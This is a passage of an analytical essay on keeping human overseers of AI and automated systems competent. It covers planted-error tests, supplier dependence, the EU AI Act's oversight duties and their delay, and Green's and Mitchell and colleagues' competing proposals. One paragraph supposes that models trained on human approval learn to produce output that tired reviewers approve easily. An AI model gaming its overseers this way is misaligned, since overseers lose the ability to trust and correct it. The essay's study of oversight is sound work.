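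In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually.

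In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that soldiers can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand if they have good character, practised judgement and a basic knowledge of what the system does. They would therefore train soldiers in more than technical skill. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to shoot. Wood and Rebera think that noticing such reasons depends on a sensitivity that nobody can write down as rules.

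This is a good account of what a human might add to an accurate machine, but it rests on argument rather than a trial. Wood and Rebera think many of the qualities involved cannot be quantified, so an army could find it hard to tell whether its training had produced them. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, even an officer of excellent character will judge poorly after several hundred approvals in a day.

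### Planted errors and tests without the tool

An organisation can measure its staff's unaided performance by switching the tool off, as in the studies of pilots and endoscopists. It can also test how well staff check the tool by planting errors in the tool's output and counting how many they catch. Airport security services already do this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

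The two tests detect different problems. A reviewer who does well with the tool off but misses planted errors still has the skill but has stopped using it, so a break or a change of duties may help. A reviewer who does badly on both tests needs practice. Gan and Gan propose detection tests of this kind to estimate how much skill an organisation needs and how fast that skill fades. The tests would also reveal automation bias and checkers that have failed without anyone noticing. Nobody has yet followed an organisation long enough to confirm that the tests predict how its staff perform in a real failure.

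Planted errors may also keep people attentive. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 items, and a manager plants ten more. The reviewer now encounters 11 errors instead of one, and gets the regular experience of failure that helped Bahner's students. But because errors are 11 times as common as usual, the reviewer's score may overstate how well they would do without the planted ones.

A fair test of a reviewer needs many planted errors. If the reviewer catches 16 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The errors must also resemble the ones the machine makes, and someone has to remove any the reviewer misses before they cause harm.

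Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for overseers of AI agents to catch. They would also track signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without paying attention. For example, a reviewer whose employer times each review can leave the page open and look at something else.

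### Keeping a way to leave the supplier

The evidence for remedies to supplier dependence consists of arguments and a few episodes, because researchers cannot randomly assign hospitals to lose their vendors. Holding a local copy of a model keeps it out of the supplier's control and lets the user decide how it fits into the work. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* suggests that a clinic running its own model can require a clinician's acknowledgement before anything further happens. This rule ensures that the clinician clicks to acknowledge the output, but Skitka's "Verify" prompt gives reason to doubt that it ensures they check it. The clinic also takes over the supplier's job of finding faults and replacing the model when it becomes outdated.

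A second supplier protects against interruptions only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If each service is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, compared with more than three and a half days for one. But if half of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that hosts both, they will be down together for almost two days a year. The second system must also be ready to use, so the customer has to pay for it and give staff some regular work on it.

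Switching is quicker when systems are interoperable, meaning they can exchange data and work with one another's products. If a hospital has one month's notice and a replacement takes six months to install, cutting installation to one month would remove the gap. Kapoor and colleagues want open standards for AI agents because they expect platform companies to make their services work best with their own agents. They also want public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. A standard can allow a user's records to be moved to the new system, but what staff have learned about when to doubt the old one won't carry over, because the new system will make different mistakes.

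A contract can cover some of this by giving the customer time to test every update before it takes effect. Staff could then learn how the tool has changed before they have to answer for its output. But the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how slowly courts settle disagreements with a supplier. None of these four measures helps a person who can no longer do or check the work.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

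The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the broadest legal duty to keep overseers capable. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act does not apply to purely military systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

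Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a limited safeguard, since Skitka's briefing reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Gan and Gan point out a larger gap, which is that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they can still do the task when part of the system is unavailable. An employer could appoint a skilled overseer who, by the fifth year, has not done the task alone since being appointed.

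Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because in Skitka's experiment, a pilot and co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring did not make significantly fewer errors than people working alone.

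Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The delay gives companies more time to test whether their overseers can do the job, but it also lets more staff get used to the tools before the duties begin.

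### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 such policies and argued from the evidence that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies nevertheless make governments' use of faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a risk score by saying that a judge makes the final decision. Officials and vendors then escape responsibility for choosing the tool, and the judge gets the blame for its errors.

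Green proposes *institutional* oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This reverses the burden of proof, because critics now usually have to show that oversight has failed.

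The sepsis model's failures support Green's approach, because an independent test before hospitals adopted the model could have revealed problems that no doctor could see from a single patient. The Pentagon's review of new autonomous weapons by senior officials is similar but doesn't include public approval, which secrecy would often make impossible.

Institutions can also become dependent. A small agency may have to rely on the vendor for data and expertise, and its approval could then become a formality, like a tired reviewer's. Delaying an algorithm also does harm if the officials it would assist are making worse decisions without it. Green's test would need to compare the tool and its overseers with current practice, since no form of oversight catches everything.

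### Better design or a ban

Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis, and cite him as one of the few who have asked whether effective oversight is possible in a given system. But they think good design can achieve this, and propose measures for overseeing AI agents, including forcing questions, planted errors, unaided practice, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and stop people from reviewing work they benefit from approving. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have the advantage of still working after a reviewer's judgement has begun to decline.

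Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Others think better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that companies train many models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward the models for output that is easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further. This feedback loop is plausible, but they have not measured it.

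One promising proposal is for agents to request approval less often. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and a proper check takes two minutes, its user must spend six hours and 40 minutes a day checking. If the agent asks only about the 20 actions with serious consequences, the checks take 40 minutes. The other 180 actions depend on limits that someone set in advance, which can be adequate control if the limits are narrow and the facts they are based on don't change.

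Nobody has tested all the measures together, and the best-studied ones have had partial or inconsistent effects. Ghosh and colleagues' results also suggest that adding more measures does not always help. Green therefore differs most from Mitchell and colleagues on what to do while the evidence is missing. Green thinks the agency should wait, while Mitchell and colleagues call on developers to build better support for overseers into systems that are already spreading.

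Others would forbid certain uses altogether. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited several practices, including some kinds of social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition at work. A ban makes most sense where errors are grave and irreversible and nobody has time to catch them, or where the purpose is wrong even if the machine works perfectly. It also prevents dependence from developing, but it gives up any benefit the tool would have brought.

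Legislators sometimes define a ban by the role a human plays in the decision. The AI Act prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but it allows software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Whether a police force complies depends on how much of the assessment its officers make themselves.
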